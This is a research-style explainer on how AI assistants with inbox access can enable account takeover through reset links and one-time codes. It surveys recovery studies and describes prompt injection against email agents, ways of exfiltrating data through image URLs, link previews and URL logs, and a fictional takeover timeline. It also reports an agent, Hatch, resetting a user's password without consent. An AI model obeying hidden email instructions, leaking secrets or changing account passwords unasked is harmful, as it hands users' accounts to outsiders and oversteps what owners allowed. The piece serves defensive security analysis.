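# Read access to email and SMS inboxes as a route to account takeover

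## How websites use email and text messages to prove who you are

Account recovery is how an online service lets someone who cannot sign in regain access to an account. Most services do this through a channel the owner registered earlier, usually an email address or mobile number, and treat anyone who can read messages sent there as the owner. People now connect AI assistants to their mailboxes to search and summarise their mail, so these assistants can also read recovery messages sent by email.

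Suppose a woman has given such an assistant permission to read her email, but not to send, move or delete it. One night someone enters her address in the "forgot your password?" form of an online shop where she has an account, and the shop emails her a link for choosing a new password. In the morning she asks the assistant what has come in, and it reads that message along with the others. She never gave the assistant any permission over her shop account, but it now has a link that lets anyone who opens it set a new password there until the link expires.

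The example suggests that permission to read an inbox gives at least some control over the accounts its owner could recover through it. It doesn't establish full control of every such account, because the assistant did not ask for the link and has not opened it, and the shop might have required more than a link before letting anyone in. How much control read access gives depends on such details, starting with what the shop does when it receives the request.

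### Recovery from the service's side

A website cannot see who is at the keyboard, so it normally accepts a password as proof of identity. Its record of the account holds a username, some stored form of the password and a few contact details. When a user forgets the password, the usual remedy relies on those contact details. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022), a study of security failures in how websites create accounts, describes this remedy in general terms as sending a "secret capability" to the registered email address or phone number. In computer security, a capability is a token that gives some power to whoever holds it.

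To reset a password, a user typically enters a username or email address. The service generates a random value, stores it (or a scrambled version of it) with the account and an expiry time, and sends it to the address on file. When someone returns the value, the service checks that it has not expired or been used before, then lets that person choose a new password. This process confirms that the person has the secret sent to that inbox, but does not establish who they are.

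*User authentication on the web* (Bonneau, 2012), a lecture, shows a password reset email from the music site Last.fm that follows this pattern. The email contains a web address with two values, one that identifies the account and one that serves as the key. It opens by telling the recipient that "someone" has asked for a new password, which is accurate because the site does not yet know who asked.

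*Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) presents a general model with three phases: registration, when the site collects the details it will need later; password setup; and recovery. In the recovery phase, the user requests recovery, the site validates the request, and the site then re-establishes a password that both sides know. Some sites try to authenticate the user during validation. They may ask security questions or request the last password the user can remember. Many have used only a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When a site does not authenticate the user at this stage, access to the email or text message it sends is the only proof of identity.

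(Al Maqbali and Mitchell speak of "password recovery" and keep "account recovery" for harder cases, such as a user who has forgotten the username as well. The wider sense, which covers both, is the more convenient one here.)

After a password reset, some sites require the user to sign in again with the new password, while others let the user continue straight into the account. Some also email the owner a notice that the password has changed. Someone locked out of a mailbox cannot read a reset message sent to it, so mail providers commonly ask in advance for an alternative address, whose inbox can then be used to recover the first.

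### Reset links, one-time codes and sign-in links

An authentication message is any email or text that carries the secret, usually as a reset link, a one-time code or a sign-in link.

A reset link is a web address containing a secret token, and opening it leads to a page for setting a new password. Each site decides how long its links stay valid. Al Maqbali and Mitchell saw no reason for a link to last longer than a few hours, but one they tested from the shopping site rosegal.com still worked after five months. Once someone uses a link to set a new password, the old password stops working, and that person can keep logging in at least until the owner recovers the account.

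One-time codes are short because people have to type them. A typical code has six digits, which gives a million possibilities. A computer could try them all, so a careful service limits the number of attempts and makes the code expire quickly. Text messages used for verification mostly carry codes of this kind, as do many emails. Some services instead send a temporary password, which the user must replace at first use; Wikipedia's lasted a week at the time of Al Maqbali and Mitchell's paper. A code entered during account recovery may open the same new-password form as a reset link, but one entered during an ordinary sign-in may only supplement a password, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't have the password.

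A sign-in link, often called a magic link, lets a user sign in without a password. The user enters an email address, receives a link and opens it to sign in, which does not change any existing password. The link usually works only once and for a short time, but opening it starts a session, a period during which the site treats the browser as signed in, and the session may last much longer than the link.

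In *Simple Authentication for the Web*, van der Horst and Seamons made an early argument for this kind of sign-in. They suggested that if being able to receive email is enough to get around a password, websites could drop the password and make email the primary way to sign in. In their view, an email provider already authenticates users for other websites whenever those sites send reset messages. Their system emailed a new, short-lived, single-use token for each sign-in. Unlike a plain sign-in link, it also required a second token, stored in the browser that made the request, so the emailed token was useless on its own.

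The sample email in their paper contains a token of 64 hexadecimal characters. Each character encodes four bits, so the token has 256 bits and 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, far too many to guess. But length protects only against guessing. Someone who can read the message can copy the token as easily as a six-digit code, and a short lifetime helps only if the token expires before that person uses it.

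### The assumption of a private inbox

All three kinds of message rest on the assumption that only the user can read them. In Al Maqbali and Mitchell's model, use of the emailed secret implicitly authenticates the user, "assuming that only the user can access emails" sent to that address. Raponi and Di Pietro (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security*, make this a formal assumption of email recovery and note that recovery by text message needs the equivalent, that only the holder of the phone can read what the site sends to it. In *Email-based password recovery*, which surveys actual recovery emails, Al Maqbali and Mitchell say it is vital that third parties do not see the email, because they could use the secret in it to hijack the recovery.

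Websites came to rely so heavily on email to verify identity partly because the alternatives were worse. Garfinkel (2003) named the practice in *Email-Based Identification and Authentication*. The email address identifies the user, and the ability to receive mail at that address authenticates them. He compared this method with public key infrastructure, in which an outside authority issues certificates that tie a cryptographic key to a named person. According to Raponi and Di Pietro's summary, he found two weaknesses in the email method. It is only as strong as the mail servers and the mailbox passwords, and the people who run the servers can read and copy the mail that passes through them. He still thought the risks were manageable. As van der Horst and Seamons report his argument, so many websites had adopted the method that it could hardly be ruinous, and many of them could not afford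 the alternatives.

Garfinkel's doctoral thesis two years later, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005), supports the second half of that argument. He counted 26 steps to obtain a free personal certificate from Thawte, a company that issued them. Applicants had to supply a national identification number and a date of birth, among other things, but he concluded that Thawte verified only the email address. The certificate, supposedly a rival to email-based identification, therefore also depended on access to an inbox.

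The thesis also presents email-based identification as a pattern for other designers to reuse. It is attractive because a site that people visit twice a year can rely on the authentication of a system they use every day. Among the results, Garfinkel lists the drawback that anyone with access to the email system can easily compromise further accounts. This concern is two decades old and did not arise from AI. Many websites have continued to rely mainly on the registered address, and *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, describes the result as a single point of failure.

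A second premise, easily confused with the first, is that the mailbox is at least as secure as the systems that rely on it for resets. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) identifies this as an implicit assumption. If the mailbox is less secure, recovery becomes the easy way in and weakens the whole account, a point that *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) makes about recovery methods generally. This premise concerns break-ins, so a mailbox with a strong password and an attentive owner can satisfy it even if the owner or her employer has let in a second reader.

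That situation also predates AI. Al Maqbali and Mitchell mention offices that forward an employee's mail to a colleague during illness or leave, which they consider especially hazardous if the colleague is a temporary or contract worker. They also mention addresses that pass to a new holder after someone changes jobs or providers. In these cases, reset messages reach the wrong person without anyone breaking into an account. An AI assistant with permission to read mail is in much the same position as the covering colleague, except that it can keep its access for years and may read everything.

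### Other proofs, and how software becomes a reader

Some services require two-factor authentication, which means signing in with two kinds of proof. These are typically something the user knows, such as a password, and either something they have, such as a smart card, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Many services accept a texted code as evidence that the user has their phone, although the code only shows that somebody could read the text.

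A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. It sits on the user's device or syncs between her devices, and she unlocks it with a fingerprint or a PIN. The device then uses the passkey to sign a challenge from the website, which holds only the matching public key. Logging in with a passkey sends nothing to the inbox, but a site that accepts passkeys may well keep email recovery for people who lose their device.

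The assistant does not normally need the mailbox password. Instead, the mail provider shows the owner a consent screen listing one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. If the owner agrees, the provider issues an access token, a credential that the assistant sends with each request and that works only within the granted scopes. Providers name and divide their mail scopes differently.

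A connector links an AI assistant to an outside account such as a mailbox. It uses the access token to fetch messages and passes their text to the assistant's language model. The model can then use anything in those messages, including a password reset link.

A read-only scope limits what the assistant may do to the mailbox, and the mail provider can enforce that limit. But the shop is not part of this arrangement. Its link works for anyone who opens it, and it has no way of knowing that the owner meant her assistant only to read.

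Someone other than the owner may also influence what the assistant does with the messages it reads. In indirect prompt injection, a person places instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the fetched text together and does not reliably distinguish between them. Anyone who knows the woman's address can send her an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to find the shop's message and pass on the link. Whether the assistant complies, and whether it can send the link to that person, depends on the product.

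## From reading a message to controlling the account, step by step

To take over an account through its recovery messages, someone has to get the service to send an authentication message (trigger), someone has to see the secret in it (read), and someone has to submit that secret to the service (redeem). One person or program can do all three steps, or several can share them. An assistant with a read-only mail scope can do the reading, so how useful its access is to an outsider depends on who can do the other two steps.

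Whether an AI assistant with access to someone's email can take over their other accounts depends mostly on what tools it has besides the mailbox. An assistant that can only read can't take over an account, because it can neither request a password reset nor complete one. In an interview for Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava said that an agent with access to someone's email can potentially reset that person's banking and shopping passwords. Bhargava, who co-founded Descope, a company that sells identity products, was talking about agents in general, many of which can also browse the web and send mail.

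### What each step requires

To trigger a reset, an attacker usually needs only the victim's email address and a guess about where she has accounts. The "forgot your password?" form has to be open to everyone because the people who need it cannot sign in. The victim also triggers messages herself whenever she resets a password or asks for a sign-in link, and her assistant reads those too. A service can make triggering harder by asking a security question first or by limiting requests per account. A CAPTCHA does little to stop someone filling in the form by hand. Codes that supplement a password are harder to trigger, since the service normally sends one only after someone has entered the right password.

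The outsider may even choose where the recovery code goes. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency NIST writes for federal systems, allows a user to register several recovery addresses. The service sends the code to whichever one the person requesting recovery picks. Someone who knows that a victim's assistant reads her email but not her texts can therefore pick email.

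Reading requires access to the inbox while the secret is still valid. The mail scope grants that access, but whether the assistant reads the message in time depends on how often it runs. An assistant that checks for mail every few minutes will see most secrets before they expire, whereas one that runs only when its user asks may see few. Omitting the link from the assistant's summary doesn't help, because the language model has already received the link and can repeat it later in the same session. The only way to stop this step is to keep the message from reaching the assistant at all.

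Redeeming the secret requires sending it in a web request, which can come from the outsider's laptop or the assistant's browsing tool. A one-time code gives the outsider a small advantage because the page waiting for the code is usually open in the browser that requested it. This step fails if the secret has expired, the owner has already used it, or the service requires more than the secret.

The browser token in van der Horst and Seamons's scheme stops someone who only intercepts the email, but not an outsider who made the request, because that outsider's browser already holds the token and only the emailed one is missing. NIST sets a stricter condition for accounts at its second assurance level, which requires two-factor authentication. To recover one of these accounts, a person must supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, supply one code plus another authenticator already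 tied to the account, or repeat the original identity check. An email inbox normally supplies only one of the two codes. For accounts below that level, NIST accepts a single code.

### Four kinds of assistant

Suppose an outsider wants the woman's account at the online shop, and the shop requires only the emailed secret. The table shows how far the outsider gets with four kinds of assistant.

| Assistant | Who triggers | Who reads | Who redeems | Does the takeover complete? |
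|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reader, with no other tool and no way to send data out | Outsider | Assistant | Nobody | No. The secret stays with the assistant until it expires. |
| Reader that can also open web addresses | Outsider | Assistant | Assistant, if opening the link is enough | Sometimes. The tool may redeem a sign-in link, but it cannot type a code or fill in a new-password form. |
| Hijacked reader that passes the secret to an outsider | Outsider | Assistant | Outsider | Yes, if the secret reaches the outsider before it expires. |
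| Agent with a full browser | Agent | Agent | Agent | Yes. The secret never has to leave the agent. |

Read access alone can't take over an account if the reader is isolated, meaning it can neither act on what it reads nor pass it on. Suppose an outsider requests a password reset for a woman's shop account and emails her hidden instructions, which her AI assistant follows as far as it can. The assistant can read the reset link, but it has no tool to open the link and no way to send it to the outsider. The link expires, and her account stays as it was.

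*Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes a similar setup, used by someone Fowler spoke to, in which an isolated agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent can write draft replies to a text file for a person to review. Because the file is plain text, nobody can hide instructions in HTML markup. Fowler thinks this setup avoids the main danger but leaves some risk, and he accepts that it makes the agent far less capable.

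Some of the remaining risk comes from the assistant's output. If links in its replies are clickable, a hijacked assistant can show its user a link to the outsider's server with the secret attached, and clicking it sends the secret. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 63 email agents in real use, points out that a hijacked agent can also give its user false information, even without permission to change the mailbox. If the product stores its conversations, anyone who can read them can open a link they contain while it is still valid.

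So the objection holds only if the assistant is really isolated. A read-only mail scope does not isolate it, because the scope does not limit the assistant's browser, chat window or other connectors.

### When opening a link changes something

A tool that only opens web addresses and returns the page's text seems to be another form of reading, and the technical standard for the web partly supports that view. Clicking a link makes a browser send a GET request, which asks a server for a page, while submitting a form usually sends a POST request, which gives the server data to act on. *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, by the software consultancy thoughtbot, explains that the standard classes GET as "safe", meaning "essentially read-only", and POST as unsafe. Infusionsoft's developer guide *HTTP Methods* takes the same definition from the current version of the standard.

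But websites can break this rule, and one-click sign-in links do so by design. The user expects to be signed in as soon as she clicks, so the site has to accept the token and start a session in response to a GET request. The same thing happens when any program fetches the address.

Developers learned this from security software that opens links in incoming mail to check for threats. Supabase's *OTP Verification Failures*, a help page from a company that provides sign-in systems, warns that such scanners can use up the token in a reset email before its owner opens the link. *Shy One Time*, about an add-on for the website software Drupal, describes the same problem with the one-time login links sent to people who forget their passwords. In the forum thread *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a developer blames a customer's security product for fetching sign-in links to make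 previews. The problem can also affect text messages. mack (2023), in *Issue with prefetching in SMS and other messaging apps*, reports that sign-in links worked by email but had already been used when testers opened them from SMS or WhatsApp.

Several of these reports are from people guessing at the cause of a complaint. Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners* offers firmer evidence. Auth0, which runs sign-in systems for other companies, can block an account after an apparent attempt to guess its password and then email the owner a link to unblock it. Some owners who opened the link got an error saying it could be used only once, but a scanner's GET request had already unblocked their accounts.

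A scanner opens links to inspect them, not to change an account. An assistant with a browsing tool could do the same by accident, for instance when its user asks whether the links in her mail are genuine, or it could be following hidden instructions.

Even then, redeeming the secret may not give anyone control of the account. A website gives the new session to the program that sent the request, usually as a cookie, a small piece of data that the program returns with each later request. If the assistant's tool discards cookies, it uses up the woman's sign-in link without gaining access. If it keeps them, the assistant is signed in to her account and can at least fetch its pages, which may list her orders and home address. The outsider still has no access unless the assistant passes something on or acts on the outsider's instructions.

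Other links have the same effect no matter who opens them. Auth0's unblock link changes the account itself, so an outsider who had been guessing the password would benefit no matter which program opened it. Similarly, opening a link that approves a sign-in waiting in another browser would let in whoever had requested it. A reset link is usually safer in this respect, because a tool limited to GET requests normally cannot submit the new-password form.

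Websites can prevent accidental redemption by having the link open a harmless page with a button, and using the token only when someone presses the button. According to ostap, a developer on a forum for the programming language Elixir, the sign-in code that the web framework Phoenix generates works this way. Nhost's *Protect your Magic Links from email clients* recommends an extra step for the same reason, using a password reset as its example. ostap asked whether a short script could press the button automatically after a moment. That would save the user a click but remove the protection against any tool that runs a page's scripts. Descope offers a compromise that shows the button to mail scanners and lets genuine users go straight through. An assistant's browsing tool may not resemble a mail scanner, so it is unclear whether it would get the button.

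Makers of AI assistants can limit which links their agents open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule under which ChatGPT automatically loads a web address only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning first. OpenAI introduced the rule to stop private data from leaking through web addresses. It should also stop the agent from opening a fresh sign-in link without warning the user, because the link contains a random token that no public index would hold. The user can still dismiss the warning and open the link.

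### The lethal trifecta, and the ways out of an assistant

An outsider who receives the secret doesn't need the assistant to redeem anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out when this kind of theft becomes possible. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
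- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

If an agent has all three, he argues, an attacker can easily trick it into finding private data and sending it to the attacker. A mailbox provides two of them, because it holds the owner's private messages and accepts messages from strangers. An assistant with access to the mailbox then needs only a way to send data out to have all three.

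Willison's example is an email addressed to his own assistant. The sender claims that Willison wants his password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox. If the assistant obeys, the sender can request a reset at any service where Willison has an account, wait for the forwarded email and use the link. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) gives a later version, which has an imaginary assistant called Marvin search the mailbox for the words "password reset" and forward whatever it finds.

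A read-only mail scope would block both versions as written, since the assistant could neither forward nor delete anything. This is probably the best argument for granting only that scope. But an assistant that can open web addresses can still leak a secret by requesting a page from the outsider's server. The address it requests can include extra text, and a six-digit code or the 64-character token from the previous section fits easily. The server's owner can then read the address in the logs, even if the page doesn't exist.

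A hijacked assistant may not need a browsing tool to leak the secret. Many chat windows display images by fetching them from a web address. If the assistant's reply contains an image whose address includes the secret, displaying the reply sends the secret to whoever runs the image's server. OpenAI notes that this can happen without the user noticing. Chat services such as Slack and Discord also fetch any posted link to show a title and picture, a feature known as unfurling. This preview sends the same kind of request as a click, as soon as the link is posted. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that an assistant posting into such a chat could leak data through the preview alone. PromptArmor, a security company, makes the same point about agents used through Telegram or Slack.

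Willison says vendors have promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Blocking it completely takes care. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office software assistant, accepted addresses under one of Microsoft's own domains, and a researcher found a page there that forwarded requests to any other server. OpenAI cites redirects like this as a reason to check the exact address instead of trusting whole sites. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related check for conversation information about to be sent to a third party. If the check finds any, the product either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

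These measures rest on the assumption that an outsider will sometimes hijack the assistant, which the study by Wu and colleagues supports. In controlled trials, standard injected commands worked 4.58% to 8.13% of the time, which suggests that current agents resist crude attempts fairly well. Instructions tailored to email agents worked in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%), and they also hijacked each of the 63 applications at least once. The attacker in these tests knew only the victim's email address, and about 90% of the applications acted without asking the user to confirm each action.

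Wu and colleagues tested for data theft by planting billing messages in a mailbox and checking whether one reached the attacker. They did not measure account takeover. They stress that the agent's permissions limit the damage, and the thefts in their tests relied on agents that could send mail. If an assistant can only read mail, an outsider would need one of the other ways to get data out. Where one exists, the objection that reading is harmless fails, because the outsider can use the link to take over the shop account even though the assistant does nothing to that account.

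### Agents that complete all three steps

An agent with a full browser can fill in the shop's form, read the resulting email and set a new password. Since the secret never leaves the agent, a defence designed to detect leaks may miss the attack. An outsider who controls the agent doesn't need the secret, because the hidden instructions can specify the new password. Willison acknowledges this limit of his trifecta framework, which concerns data theft. An agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything is a separate problem, and exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause that damage.

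Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more of these cases. Meta advises that, until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in any session. The first two, processing untrustworthy inputs and having access to sensitive systems or private data, are much like Willison's. The third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Setting a new password changes state, so the rule applies to an agent with a browser even if it cannot send data out. It also applies to an agent that can only read messages and open web addresses, if opening one of those addresses triggers an action.

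Researchers have already made a browser agent go through these steps. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) relays a finding by the browser company Brave that a malicious Reddit post could make Perplexity's Comet start an account recovery and collect the code from Gmail.

An agent might also do this with no outsider involved. Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, relays a report by The Information about Hatch, a consumer agent that Meta was testing in 2026. A Meta employee reported that Hatch had opened Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent. A reset email would explain that sequence, though Gmail may have played some other part. This evidence is second-hand and comes from one employee, but it suggests that hidden instructions are not the only danger. An agent trying to finish an ordinary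 task can run into a sign-in page and reset the password to get past it.

### What a reader cannot do

Willison's imaginary attacker asks the assistant to delete the reset emails because they would warn the owner. A program with read-only access cannot delete them, so they stay in the inbox, along with any later notice that the password has changed. NIST also requires services to notify the user after every account recovery, through all the email addresses, phone numbers and apps registered for notices. Services must support at least two such addresses for each account. If the only one on file is the address that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter to the user's postal address if it has one. A text or a letter reaches the owner outside the mailbox that her assistant reads.

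However, the notice arrives after the takeover and helps only if the owner sees it. An owner who relies on an assistant to summarize her inbox may not check it herself. A hijacked assistant can leave the notice out of the summary, even though it cannot delete it.

A reader also has to use the secret before it expires. NIST allows a recovery code to last at most 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call and at most 24 hours if sent by email, though real services vary. An assistant that summarises the mail once a day could still find a working link under the 24-hour limit, but it would miss nearly every ten-minute code. Agents that run continuously have much less trouble. When Wu and colleagues tested such agents, they gave them five minutes by default to process a message, which would leave half the life of a ten-minute code.

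The following timeline is a fictional example. The woman's assistant has read-only access to her mail and checks it every five minutes. Its chat window loads images from any website, and the shop's reset links expire after 30 minutes.

- **Minute 0.** An outsider enters her address in the shop's form and sends her an email containing hidden instructions.
- **Minute 1.** Both messages reach her inbox. The shop's link will work until minute 31.
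- **Minute 5.** The assistant reads both messages and follows the hidden instructions. It writes a summary containing an image whose address includes the link. Her chat window, open on a computer she has left running, loads the image and so sends the link to the outsider.
- **Minute 6.** The outsider opens the link and chooses a new password. The shop emails her a notice of the change.
- **Minute 10.** The assistant reads the notice but cannot delete it.
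- **Minute 45.** She looks at her inbox on her phone and finds the notice. The outsider has had the account for 39 minutes.

Small changes could have stopped the takeover. If the assistant had run only when she asked it to, at minute 45, the link would already have been expired for 14 minutes, though a link that lasted 24 hours would still have worked. If the chat window had refused to load the image, and the assistant had no other way to send the link out, the link would have stayed in the conversation until it expired. And if the shop had also required a code from her phone, the outsider could not have used the link at minute 6, even though it was still valid.

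## How many accounts an email or SMS inbox opens

The online shop in the timeline required only an emailed link. How far an outsider could get with the woman's other accounts depends on what each service requires. Finding out is tedious because someone has to open an account, claim to have forgotten the password, and record what the service asks for. Several groups of researchers have done this. In their counts, an inbox opens an account if someone who can trigger, read and use the messages sent there can sign in.

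### Email alone, from 2010 to 2019

Email recovery was already the norm in 2010, when Bonneau and Preibusch surveyed 150 websites. About 80% let users reset a password by email, according to *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025), and about a third emailed users their forgotten password.

Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key* (2018), started from the 500 websites with the most traffic. They managed to open accounts at 245, of which 239 had a recovery procedure, and they went through each procedure by hand. The journal version (2022), by Li and colleagues, covers the same 239 sites. It gives several percentages that are easy to confuse, because each adds a condition to the one before:

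- Email plays some part in recovery at 232 sites (97.1%).
- Email alone is enough to reset the password at 213 sites (89.1%).
- At 201 sites (84.1%), the intruder can also learn the username, because it is the email address or because the site will email it.
- At 194 sites (81.1%), the site also lets the intruder sign in from an unfamiliar computer.

To test the last condition, the researchers signed in to every site from one computer each day for a week. Three weeks later they signed in again using a different browser and operating system, through a connection that made them appear to be in another country. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for more proof.

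Both versions also state in their introductions that 92.5% of the services "rely on emails to reset user passwords". That works out to 221 sites, which matches none of the counts above, and neither version explains it. The figures to quote are 89.1% for email as a sufficient recovery method and 81.1% for getting all the way into the account.

Even the 81.1% figure applies only to accounts whose owners have left two-factor authentication off. Thirty-five of the sites offered it, but Li and colleagues still counted them as open because all 35 had it off by default. They also cite an estimate that no more than 6.4% of Google users had turned it on in 2015.

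Financial sites were the exception, as email alone could not reset the password at any of the six in the sample. The sample included so few because the researchers could not test most online banks, which let only existing customers register.

At the time, access to the phone alone was enough at far fewer sites, 40 (16.7%). When the researchers checked again in April 2019, 198 of the 239 sites had not changed their procedure. Among those that had, more now accepted email alone, and more had added the phone as a way to access the account.

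An intruder who signs in cannot always spend the owner's money. Walmart and Gap required the card's security code again before accepting an order, and Amazon required the full payment details if the delivery address was new. eBay let the researchers change the address without another check. Every site where they examined what damage an intruder could do revealed at least some private information, such as a phone number, birthdate or home address.

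### How a password reset can cancel the second factor

Li and colleagues treated two-factor authentication as stopping the intruder. Wang and colleagues asked whether it does, since sites must also help people who forget their passwords. Between August and October 2024 they tested 50 major websites: ten each in shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, and five each in email and financial services. At each site they signed in normally and then used the "forgot password" procedure. Where the site offered two-factor authentication, they repeated both with it turned on. A second researcher independently repeated all the steps.

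They write the results in a compact notation. Each letter stands for something a person can present:

- **P** is the password.
- **E** is a code or link sent by email.
- **S** is a code sent by text message or voice call.
- **A** is a code from an authenticator app, which generates short-lived codes on the owner's phone, or one of the backup codes that replace the app if she loses it.
- **K** is a passkey.
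- **Q** is the answer to a security question.

X stands for access to the account, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The arrow ⇐ means that what is on its right is enough to obtain what is on its left.

Take a site that asks for a password and a texted code at sign-in, and that also resets forgotten passwords by texted code. Its two rules are:

X ⇐ P∧S

P ⇐ S

On its own, the sign-in rule describes two-factor authentication as most people understand it. But the reset rule means that anyone with S can also get P. So wherever the sign-in rule asks for P, either P or S will do:

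X ⇐ (P∨S)∧S

Multiplying this out gives (P∧S)∨(S∧S). The second bracket is just S, since presenting the same factor twice adds nothing. That leaves (P∧S)∨S, and the part with the password is now redundant, because anyone who meets it has S already. The result is:

X ⇐ S

Checking the four possible intruders confirms this. An intruder with neither factor or only the password cannot get in, but one with both can. An intruder with only the texts can also get in, by resetting the password with one code and signing in with a second. Access therefore depends only on S, even though the owner sees two separate checks each time she signs in. For sites with more factors and alternatives, Wang and colleagues do the same simplification with Karnaugh maps, grids that have one cell for each combination of factors and make redundant conditions easy to spot.

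If the site instead sends its reset link by email (P ⇐ E) and still asks for a texted code at sign-in, the same substitution gives X ⇐ E∧S, so an intruder who does not know the password needs both inboxes. At a site without two-factor authentication, where X ⇐ P and P ⇐ E, the rules reduce to X ⇐ E, as at the woman's shop.

### What each inbox opens

Of the 50 sites, 49 let users sign in with a single factor, and 33 offered two-factor authentication. Only one site required two-factor authentication, so most of the 33 are also among the 49 and were tested with it turned off. The table shows how many accounts someone could enter without the password, taking resets into account. The last row is calculated from the patterns that Wang and colleagues published.

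| Messages the outsider can use | Two-factor off (49 sites) | Two-factor on (33 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Email only | 44 (89.8%) | 6 (18.2%) |
| Texts only | 31 (63.3%) | 9 (27.3%) |
| Email and texts | 48 (98.0%) | 25 (75.8%) |

With two-factor authentication off, an outsider who can read someone's email gets into most sites by resetting the password. Of the 49 sites, 8 accepted an emailed code or link in place of a password at sign-in, and another 36 let the outsider choose a new password using an emailed reset.

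With two-factor authentication on, email alone could still reset the password at 18 of the 33 sites, but it opened the account at only six. At the other 12, the outsider could change the woman's password but would then be asked for something that was not in her email. The second factor therefore usually keeps out an assistant that can read only email, which is more protection than the word "illusion" in the title suggests.

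Someone with access to texts could reset the password at fewer sites than someone with access to email, 11 by the same arithmetic, but could get into the account at nine of those 11. This is because texted codes are a very common second factor. Of the 33 sites, 27 accepted a password plus a text, while 12 accepted a password plus an email. A site that uses texts for resets is therefore likely to use them at sign-in too, and then someone who can read the texts can pass both checks. In all, access to a single inbox, email or SMS, was enough to get into 12 of the 33 sites, so the second factor there added no protection against someone with that access.

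An account stays in these counts after its owner registers a passkey. Fourteen of the 33 sites supported passkeys alongside two-factor authentication, but no site in the study relied on them exclusively. A passkey therefore adds another "or" to the notation and leaves the routes through email and texts open.

### The count for someone who reads both inboxes

The number of accounts that email and texts open together can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' patterns, although they do not report it. Email alone opens accounts on 44 of the 49 single-factor sites. Three more sites accept a text and one accepts either a text or an authenticator code, which brings the total to 48. The last site requires both an emailed message and the answer to a security question.

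The 33 two-factor sites need more care because many have several alternative ways in. The table sorts the published patterns by what someone who can read the messages would need to get in. The number after each pattern shows how many sites follow it.

| What is enough to sign in | Patterns | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Email alone, but not texts alone | E (3) | 3 |
| Texts alone, but not email alone | S (1); A∨S (1); K∨S (1); (A∧E)∨S (2); (A∧E)∨(A∧K)∨S (1) | 6 |
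| Either inbox alone | E∨S (1); E∨K∨S (1); A∨E∨S (1) | 3 |
| Both inboxes together | E∧S (3); (A∧E)∨(E∧S) (1); (A∧E)∨(E∧S)∨K (4); (A∧E)∨(A∧S)∨(E∧S)∨K (2); (A∧E)∨(A∧K)∨(E∧S)∨(K∧S) (2); (A∧K)∨(E∧S)∨(K∧S) (1) | 13 |
| Not even both inboxes | A∧E (3); (A∧E)∨(A∧S) (3); (A∧E)∨(A∧S)∨K (2) | 8 |

The top four rows add up to 25 of 33 sites, or about 76%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that someone with a passkey and access to email and texts can enter 27 sites. Two of those 27 have the pattern (A∧E)∨(A∧S)∨K, which such a person can satisfy only with the passkey, so removing them leaves 25.

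Of the 25 sites that someone with both inboxes can open, email alone opens six and texts alone open nine. More than half require both. Giving one assistant access to email and texts therefore creates a greater risk than the two modest risks added together.

At the eight sites where someone who can read both email and SMS still can't get into an account, the missing factor is always the authenticator app (at two of them, a passkey would also work). The app helps because its codes never pass through an inbox, but an owner can email herself a copy of her backup codes. The notation treats a backup code as equal to the app, so anyone who can read that email has the missing factor. With A as well as E and S, an attacker can get into accounts at all 33 sites.

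These figures are raised by Wang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker already knows the owner's personal data, such as her date of birth and Social Security number, because such data leaks and is hard to change. A site that asks for an emailed code and a Social Security number therefore counts as open to email alone. Li and colleagues assumed that the intruder knows nothing about the victim, so they would have counted the same site as closed. Because the assumptions differ, the similarity between the 89.1% from their survey and the 89.8% from the later one is partly luck and doesn't establish that the rate was stable over several years.

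### When someone claims to have lost the phone

When a user loses their phone, a site has to decide whether to let them in without the authenticator app. Wang and colleagues did not contact support staff, so their counts leave out recovery through support. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tested account recovery at 71 websites in *We've Disabled MFA for You*. They opened accounts in August and September 2022, turned on two-factor authentication, waited a week, and tried to get in without the second factor or backup codes. Where a site had no automatic procedure, they wrote to its support desk and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

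Amft and colleagues regained 37 of the 71 accounts (52.1%). They report that email access was sufficient for 26 of the 37, which works out to about 37% of all 71 accounts. Wang and colleagues mistakenly cite the 52.1% figure as the share recovered through email access alone.

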